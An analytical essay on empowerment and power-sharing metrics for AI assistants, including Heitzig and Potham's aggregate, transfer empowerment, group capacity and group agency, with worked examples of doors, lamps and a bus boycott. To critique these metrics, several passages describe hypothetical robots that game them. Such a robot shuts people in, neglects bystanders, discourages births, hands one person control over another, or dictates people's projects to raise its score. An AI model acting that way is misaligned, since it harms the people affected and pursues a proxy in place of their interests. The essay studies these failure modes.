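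The protection of the last choice covers a trade with only one other person. Suppose three people have 1 bit each. If ξ is 1, a robot could reduce one of them to zero and still raise the aggregate, provided the other two ended up with more than 2 bits each. Heitzig and Potham give the general rule in their later paper: gains to k others, who start with 1 bit each, can't make up for one person's loss of their only bit if k is at most 2^ξ − 1. In a town of a million such people, protecting each person against all the rest would take a ξ of about 20. At that value, someone with one bit less than a neighbour has about a million times the weight, so the robot would neglect almost everyone to make a tiny improvement for the worst-off.

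In practice the danger is smaller if most people have plenty of power, because the formula gives their gains little weight. With ξ at 1 and everyone else at 10 bits, more than 512 people would each have to gain enormously to justify removing one person's last bit. The protection is weakest among people who all have little power, where a robot may be most likely to sacrifice one for the others.

For most relationships between resources and power, Heitzig and Potham's robot would split a resource equally between two people. The exception is a resource that is worth much more undivided. Suppose one wheelchair gives its user 2 bits of power and half a wheelchair gives no power. The robot would give the whole chair to one person, because that outcome (2 bits and 0 bits) scores −0.32, while splitting the chair (0 bits each) scores −1.

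The aggregate also depends on how many people there are. It is 1 for two people with 2 bits of power each and 0 for four such people, and adding anyone with finite power lowers it. A robot that maximized it could therefore have a reason to discourage births. It might even have a reason to let people die, unless the designer counted the dead in the sum as having 0 bits. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that questions about population and about who counts as human would arise in very large settings.

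Heitzig and Potham note that the list of goals can distort the measure of power when it divides some goals more finely than others. This can make comparisons between people in bits misleading. If the list distinguishes eight kinds of tea that Maya can make but has one entry for all of Leo's music, Maya will look more powerful than she is, and a robot designed to promote equality will direct its help to Leo.

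An assistant with a single user could use the aggregate as a limit instead of a target. Heitzig and Potham suggest that a robot might help its user in any way that isn't expected to leave long-term aggregate power below its present level. This limit would stop Maya's robot from shutting Leo in to give her one more bit. But it would let the robot leave a stranger trapped in a corner, because that wouldn't lower the aggregate. It would also allow one bystander to lose power if enough other people gained it.

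None of this has much experimental support yet. In the 2025 paper's experiment, the robot learned in all five training runs to fetch a key, unlock a door and step out of the way. The grid contained only one person, so the experiment could not test how the robot would divide power between people.

### Control over another person

When an assistant shuts Leo in to give Maya another room, the aggregate falls, and the separate scores show that Leo lost but not who has power over him. Leo would have 0 bits whether a burst pipe had jammed his door, the robot had blocked it, or Maya held the key and opened it only when he pleased her. The aggregate depends only on how much power each person has, so it cannot distinguish between these cases when the amounts are equal.

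The measure may even count control over others as a benefit. Heitzig and Potham allow any condition of the world to be a goal, so Maya's list could include "Leo stays in tonight" and "Leo goes out tonight". Suppose Leo has 3 bits and Maya has 1, and the robot lets Maya, instead of Leo, decide whether Leo goes out. If this decision is independent of their other choices, each now has 2 bits. The sum is still 4, but the aggregate with ξ at 1 rises from 0.68 to 1, so a robot trying to distribute power fairly would have a reason to give Maya this control over Leo.

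Each person's list of goals could exclude those about other people's lives, but that would also exclude ordinary goals such as having a friend to dinner. Heitzig and Potham say they did not investigate people's ability to influence other people's power, and they recommend studying it with game theory and evidence about how people behave.

A measure of influence between two particular people already exists. Van der Heiden and colleagues define transfer empowerment as the greatest mutual information that one agent's action could have with another agent's next action:

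E(k → j) = max I(action of k now ; action of j at the next step)

The maximum is over the ways agent k might behave, while agent j responds according to its policy. Unlike a sum of individual powers, the measure has a direction, so k's influence over j can differ from j's influence over k. Suppose a waiter works on Sunday if the manager puts him on the rota and stays at home otherwise, and the manager draws up the rota regardless of what the waiter does. The manager then has 1 bit of influence over the waiter, and the waiter has 0 bits over the manager.

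Van der Heiden and colleagues added transfer empowerment to the agents' reward so that the agents would respond to their partners rather than rely on fixed expectations of them. That is a sensible aim for a team, but responsiveness and subordination can produce the same transfer empowerment value. A dancer who steps left or right as her partner leads also gives him 1 bit of influence over her next step. Distinguishing her position from the waiter's would require knowing what would happen to each of them if they refused.

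## Power-with: what people can do only together

Two dancers can do a lift that neither could do alone. Transfer empowerment leaves the lift out, because it measures only what one dancer can get the other to do. A dancer's own empowerment includes the lift only if her partner is likely to cooperate. If he stops coming to practice, her empowerment no longer includes the lift, even though the two of them could still do it together.

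### Control of people and control of a situation

Mary Parker Follett ran community centres in Boston before lecturing to business managers in the 1920s. In her 1925 lecture "Power", she contrasted coercive power-over with power-with, which people develop jointly. A summary of her ideas by IESE Business School gives two reasons why she thought power-over was the wrong goal. One was the legal distinction between a master's rights over a slave and rights with a servant. The other was that people don't want anyone to have power over them, so workers resist their managers' power and employers resist unions that try to gain power over them. She thought people should work out how to control a situation together instead of how to control each other.

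In another lecture from that year, Follett described a disagreement in a small room in Harvard's library. Another reader wanted the window open and she wanted it shut. They opened a window in the next room, where nobody was sitting, so the other reader got fresh air and Follett avoided the draught. Neither had to give way, because they found an option that neither had started with.

The political theorist Hannah Arendt defined power in *On Violence* (1970) as "the human ability not just to act but to act in concert". She thought power always belongs to a group and lasts only while the group stays together. One person can be strong, and a man with a gun can make others obey, but Arendt refused to call either of these power. In *The Human Condition* (1958), she had written that power appears when people act together and vanishes when they disperse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points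 out that this makes it unclear whether she thought people could have power without using it.

Jürgen Habermas objected that Arendt's definition leaves out strategic power, which people use to impose their will on others. Suppose a union's members meet and agree to strike. Arendt's definition fits the meeting well but not the pressure the strike then puts on the employer, which may be why they met.

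Amy Allen used Arendt's work to explain solidarity. Feminist movements had often appealed to an identity that all women supposedly share, and women whose lives didn't fit it felt excluded. In Arendt's account, people who act in concert remain different from one another and stay together by making and keeping promises. Allen therefore argues that a movement achieves solidarity through commitment rather than from a shared identity. She defines solidarity as a group's ability to act together to challenge and overturn a system of domination. This partly answers Habermas, because a group with solidarity in this sense also has an opponent.

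### Whose power it is

Pansardi and Bindi find that writers now treat power-with as a separate concept. This finding is about how writers use the term, so power-with could still be a kind of power-to.

When four neighbours carry a piano upstairs, we could say that the group has the power to move it. On this view, power-with is the power-to of a group. We could also say that each neighbour has the power to move it with the others' help, which is closer to how Abizadeh defines power-with. The two descriptions differ only in who has the power.

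They lead to different calculations, however. If the power belongs to each neighbour, we calculate one person's empowerment and treat the other three as part of the world. If it belongs to the group, we treat everyone's actions together as the actions of one agent. The result is the group capacity, which for two people is:

G(s) = max over p(a₁, a₂) of I(A₁, A₂ ; S′ | s)

Here a₁ and a₂ are the two people's actions and S′ is the state that follows. The maximum is over all joint probability distributions, including those in which the two people always choose the same action.

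### A door, a lamp and four projects

Suppose Maya and Leo face a heavy door that opens only if both of them push. (This example and the later calculations are not from the literature.) The final state records whether the door is open, so their group capacity is 1 bit. Maya's own empowerment depends on how often Leo pushes. If he never pushes, she has 0 bits. If he pushes half the time, her push works half the time, and she has 0.32 bits.

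If both people always push, each has 1 bit of empowerment, because either could keep the door shut by stopping. Their empowerment then sums to 2 bits, although the door has only two positions. The sum is 0.64 bits if each pushes half the time and 0 if neither ever pushes. The sum can therefore be higher or lower than the group's capacity, which is 1 bit in all three cases.

Now suppose a lamp on the stairs has a switch at each end and lights up when the switches match. Maya and Leo set their switches at the same moment, without seeing each other. If Leo sets his at random, the lamp comes on half the time whatever Maya does, so she has 0 bits of empowerment. The same is true of Leo if Maya chooses at random. As a pair they have 1 bit, because their two choices determine whether the lamp is on.

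If Leo leaves his switch up 90% of the time, Maya has 0.53 bits of power, and if he always leaves it up, she has 1 bit. He can increase her power just by becoming predictable. A promise can do this, which fits Arendt's view that promises hold a group together.

In the third case, Maya and Leo have a free Saturday and four possible projects: a shed, a fence, a pond and a bread oven. Each project needs two people for the whole day. If they both turn up for the same one, it gets done, and otherwise nothing does. There are five possible results, so their group capacity is log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits.

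If each person chooses a project at random, their choices match only a quarter of the time, and the pair's effective empowerment is 1.31 bits. It rises to 1.5 bits if they give up half their options, the pond and the oven, and choose at random between the other two, because their choices then match half the time.

| Case | What the other person does | One person's empowerment | Group capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
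| Door | Never pushes | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Door | Pushes half the time | 0.32 bits | 1 bit |
| Door | Always pushes | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Lamp | Sets the switch at random | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Lamp | Always leaves the switch up | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Four projects | Chooses at random | 0.5 bits | 2.32 bits |

Two people with little or no influence individually may have a good deal together, which group capacity captures and the individual figures miss. But group capacity can overstate the control people have in practice, as the lamp shows. If Maya and Leo both set their switches at random, the pair's effective empowerment is 1 bit, the maximum. An onlooker who saw both switches could predict the lamp perfectly, but Maya and Leo each see only one, so neither could predict it or turn it on when they wanted to.

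### What group capacity leaves out

The formula treats Maya and Leo as a single agent who controls both people's actions, so it leaves out the work of persuading each other and finding out what the other is doing. Two neighbours who have never spoken have the same group capacity, 2.32 bits, as two old friends who can easily agree on a project. An assistant that maximized group capacity would therefore have no reason to introduce the neighbours to each other.

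Follett's disagreement in the library shows the same omission. Both readers could have opened the window in the next room from the start, so that option already counted towards their group capacity. Thinking of it solved their problem but added nothing to the score.

Agreement can also be hard to reach when everyone knows what the group could do. The philosopher Ann Cudd uses rational choice theory to explain why oppression lasts. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes her argument, oppressed people make choices that are sensible in the short run but reinforce their group's oppression in the long run. A worker who stays out of a union to avoid trouble with her boss may be right about her own interests this year. If all her colleagues reason the same way, there will be no union, even though their group capacity is unchanged.

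Group capacity also doesn't depend on how a group makes its decisions. Suppose Maya announces the project every Saturday and Leo always joins her. Their group capacity is 2.32 bits, the same as if they talked it over as equals. Their individual scores do depend on how they decide. Maya can bring about any of the four projects, so she has 2 bits. Once she has announced one, Leo can join in or leave it undone, so he has 1 bit. If they took turns choosing, each would average 1.5 bits.

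But individual scores don't show why people go along with a decision. Leo has the same 1 bit whether he follows Maya because she knows about building or because she owns the house and could evict him. The reason matters to theorists of power. Pansardi and Bindi discuss Mark Haugaard's view that voters who lose an election and accept the result aren't dominated in a well-balanced democracy, but that a permanent minority is dominated. An electorate's group capacity is the same whether the losers change from year to year or are always the same people.

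An assistant could exploit this indifference. Suppose that each Saturday it picks one of the four projects at random and tells both people to go there, and they always obey. The pair's effective empowerment rises from 1.31 to 2 bits if the calculation ignores the announcement. An assistant rewarded for this figure would have a reason to choose their projects for them. If the calculation takes the announcement as given, as ESR's does with the assistant's actions, the score is 0 bits. The assistant would then get no credit even for suggesting a project to two people who welcomed the suggestion.

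Finally, group capacity includes what a group can do to outsiders. If Maya and Leo can hold the front door shut against a third flatmate, this increases the number of results they can produce together. Arendt would see them as acting in concert, while Habermas would point out that they are excluding someone.

### Measures for several agents

Several researchers have extended empowerment to more than one agent, though mostly for simulated agents and game characters. In *Perception-action loops of multiple agents* (2012), Philippe Capdepuy, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv studied how coordination affects agents that share an environment, where one agent's actions can mask the effects of another's.

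*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* presents a similar view. Each agent tries to control its own future states and treats the others as structured interference. Whether an agent behaves selfishly or altruistically then depends on whose empowerment the designer tells it to maximize. This treatment of other agents fits the lamp example when Leo sets his switch at random, but it fits the four projects less well because nothing would get built without Leo.

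Christian Guckelsberger, Christoph Salge and Simon Colton (2016) designed companion characters for video games using what they called coupled empowerment. The companion chooses actions that raise a weighted sum of the player's empowerment, its own empowerment, and its influence over what happens to the player. This can produce cooperation. At the heavy door, a companion that always pushes raises the player's empowerment from 0 to 1 bit, so it has a reason to help even though the sum contains no term for the pair. But the cooperation depends on the weights the designer chooses. According to van der Heiden and colleagues, researchers have used coupled empowerment to produce both supportive and antagonistic behaviour.

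"Joint empowerment", van der Heiden and colleagues' term for the capacity of all the agents' combined actions, is the closest of these measures to group capacity. Their transfer empowerment, which *Reliably Re-Acting to Partner's Actions with the Social Intrinsic Motivation* (2022) also uses, helps two agents coordinate but doesn't measure what they can do once they are coordinated.

Natasha Jaques and colleagues rewarded agents for the influence they actually have on one another. In *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), each agent simulates actions it could have taken instead, uses its own model of the other agents to predict how they would have responded, and is rewarded for its causal effect on them. The paper calls this a social form of empowerment. The agents faced social dilemmas, in which individual and collective interests conflict,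 and the paper reports that they needed the influence reward to learn to coordinate.

That result is surprising, because the reward is for power-over, whether or not the influence benefits anyone. Influence may help programs coordinate when they are all learning the same task, but among people the same reward could go to whoever the others are most afraid to contradict.

Research on assistants has paid less attention to groups. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* calculates each person's empowerment while holding everyone else's policies fixed. It mentions a "coalition objective" as an alternative, but its example is a weighted sum of the user's and the bystander's separate scores. Such a sum counts a group's ability only to the extent that it affects someone's individual score.

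### Whether individual scores are enough

Heitzig and Potham explicitly adopt this restriction as condition P0, which they call "individualism". Their aggregate depends only on how much power each person has, so two situations that give every person the same individual power must have the same aggregate, whatever the people could do together.

The four projects show what this rules out. Suppose Maya and Leo can't talk before Saturday, and each has the four projects as possible goals. To calculate Maya's chance of getting the pond if she pursues it, Heitzig and Potham average Leo's behaviour over all the goals he might have. He turns up at the pond a quarter of the time, so her chance is 1/4. Her chance is the same for each of the other projects, so with ζ = 2 and no discounting, she and Leo each have −2 bits of goal-attainment power.

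Now suppose a landlord picks one of the four projects at random and hires builders to do it, whatever Maya and Leo choose. Each project again has a chance of 1/4, so Maya and Leo again have −2 bits each. By P0, the aggregate must be the same in both situations (it is −3 bits with ξ set to 1). But in the first situation they could build anything they agreed on, so their group capacity is 2.32 bits. In the second, their group capacity is 0 because they could build nothing, even together.

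An individualist can reply that the first situation looks hopeless only because the two of them can't talk. Suppose they tell each other what they want over breakfast on Saturday, and toss a coin if they disagree. They want the same project a quarter of the time, and Maya wins the toss in half of the remaining cases, so her chance of getting her project is 5/8. Each now has 0.64 bits, and the aggregate rises from −3 to −0.36. In the situation with the landlord, talking changes nothing. Individual scores therefore do reflect the difference between the two situations, provided that the robot's model of people includes what they would do if they talked.

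Heitzig and Potham rely on this kind of reasoning. They expect their robot to follow social norms that help people attain their goals, because breaking such a norm would disrupt coordination and leave people with less power. They also have an unproven intuition that the robot would improve collective decisions by sharing information and moderating conflicts fairly. Their suggested model of behaviour includes people's habits and their expectations of one another, both of which reflect social norms.

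They add that a simple robot maximizing empowerment would ignore norms. This claim is too strong if the robot's calculation includes other people's behaviour. A household rule that the upstairs switch stays up raises Maya's empowerment from 0 to 1 bit, so a robot maximizing it would have a reason to respect the rule.

### A hundred and one passengers

The individualist's reply is less convincing for large groups. Suppose a bus company will reverse a fare rise if at least 60 of its 101 regular passengers stop travelling. The two possible results are a reversal and no reversal, so the passengers' group capacity is 1 bit. Each passenger's list of goals contains both results. The table compares four ways the passengers might behave.

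| What the passengers do | Empowerment of each passenger | Goal-attainment power of each passenger |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone else always keeps travelling | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| The others each stay away half the time, at random | 0.001 bits | −0.08 bits |
| All of them vote and follow the majority | 0.005 bits | −0.78 bits |
| Everyone else always stays away | 0 bits | 0 bits |

If everyone else stays away, the company gives in whether or not any one passenger joins, so no passenger has any empowerment. The same is true if everyone else keeps travelling, because one person staying away makes no difference. Adding up the passengers' scores therefore gives zero both when the boycott is at its strongest and when there is no boycott at all.

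Goal-attainment power also fails to distinguish these two cases. A reversal is certain in a solid boycott and impossible when nobody else joins, whatever any one passenger wants. Either way, each passenger is certain to attain one of the two goals, reversal or no reversal, and certain to miss the other. The measure counts both goals equally, so each passenger has 0 bits in both cases.

The score for voting is stranger, because with ζ at 2 it is lower than if nobody had organized anything. If the other 100 passengers are equally likely to want either result, a passenger gets the result she votes for about 54% of the time, which gives her −0.78 bits. Her score is lower because a ζ above 1 favours reliability. The result of a vote is uncertain, whereas a passenger stuck with the higher fare knows what will happen.

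The vote is uncertain because the other passengers each have an equal say. The formula treats their votes like the weather, as a source of uncertainty outside the person's control. With ζ very close to 1, voting would score about 0.11 bits and random boycotting about 0.02, which is a more sensible ranking.

A designer could also weight the goals by how likely people are to hold them, as Heitzig and Potham suggest. If nearly everyone wants the lower fare, the solid boycott would then rank far above no boycott. But the robot would have to know what the passengers want, and it would still value the boycott only because it delivers a lower fare. Arendt regarded power as an end in itself, so she might have valued the passengers' ability to act together even if the company had refused to give in.

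The individualist's reply therefore works best when coordination helps each person get their own way more often, as it does for two people with a free Saturday. It works badly when many people share a single result, because hardly anyone's own choice makes a difference. Many standard examples of power-with, such as strikes and elections, are of this kind.

### Groups as agents

A different objection to P0 is that some groups are themselves agents. Christian List and Philip Pettit defend this view in *Group Agency* (2011). They argue that a group is an agent if it forms beliefs and aims and acts on them in a reasonably consistent way. They don't assume that the group has a mind separate from its members. Their argument rests on a problem about combining people's judgements.

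Suppose the passengers elect a committee of three, which will call a boycott only if the fare rise is unfair and a boycott would work. The members vote as follows.

| Member | Is the fare rise unfair? | Would a boycott work? | Should we boycott? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second | Yes | No | No |
| Third | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Every member is consistent, but the majority answers, taken together, contradict the committee's rule. To act consistently, the committee has to override one of its majorities. If it decides by voting on the two reasons, it will call a boycott that two of its three members oppose. Nobody could work out its position just from the members' views on the boycott. List and Pettit conclude that such a group can have judgements of its own.

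This shows that a robot would need to know the committee's procedure to predict what the committee will do. It doesn't show that P0 is false, because P0 concerns what counts as an improvement, not how to predict behaviour. A designer could include the committee in the robot's model of the world and still judge the outcome only by its effect on the passengers. List and Pettit themselves think that groups matter morally only because of how they affect individuals.

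Someone who rejects P0 needs a term for groups, and Heitzig and Potham describe one in a footnote. A designer could define a group's collective power by how well it can attain collective goals, and base the aggregate on the power of every group as well as every person. The two Saturdays would then have different scores. In the first situation, Maya and Leo would be certain to complete a project they pursued together, so the pair would have 2 bits. In the second, with the landlord, the pair would have −2 bits. Applying the same aggregate formula to Maya, Leo and the pair gives −3.04 in the first situation and −3.58 in the second.

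This proposal has two difficulties. The number of possible groups grows exponentially with the number of people, so 101 passengers can form more than 10³⁰ of them. It is also unclear what it means for a group to pursue a goal when its members have never met. If the model assumes that they all cooperate, it again leaves out the difficulty of reaching agreement, and a group of strangers scores as high as a committee.

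List and Pettit's account could help with both, because it suggests counting only groups that have a way to make decisions and act on them. The committee would count, but the 101 passengers would not until they organized. Heitzig and Potham's formula would also need to change, because its aggregate falls whenever another term with finite power is added to the sum. With that change, a robot could have a reason to help the passengers form an association, since the new group would have power of its own.

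The designer would also have to decide which organized groups should count in the sum. The bus company has a board, a budget and settled aims, so it is as much a group agent as the committee. If its power counted in the same way, a robot would have a reason to protect the company's control over fares from the passengers who had just organized to challenge it.
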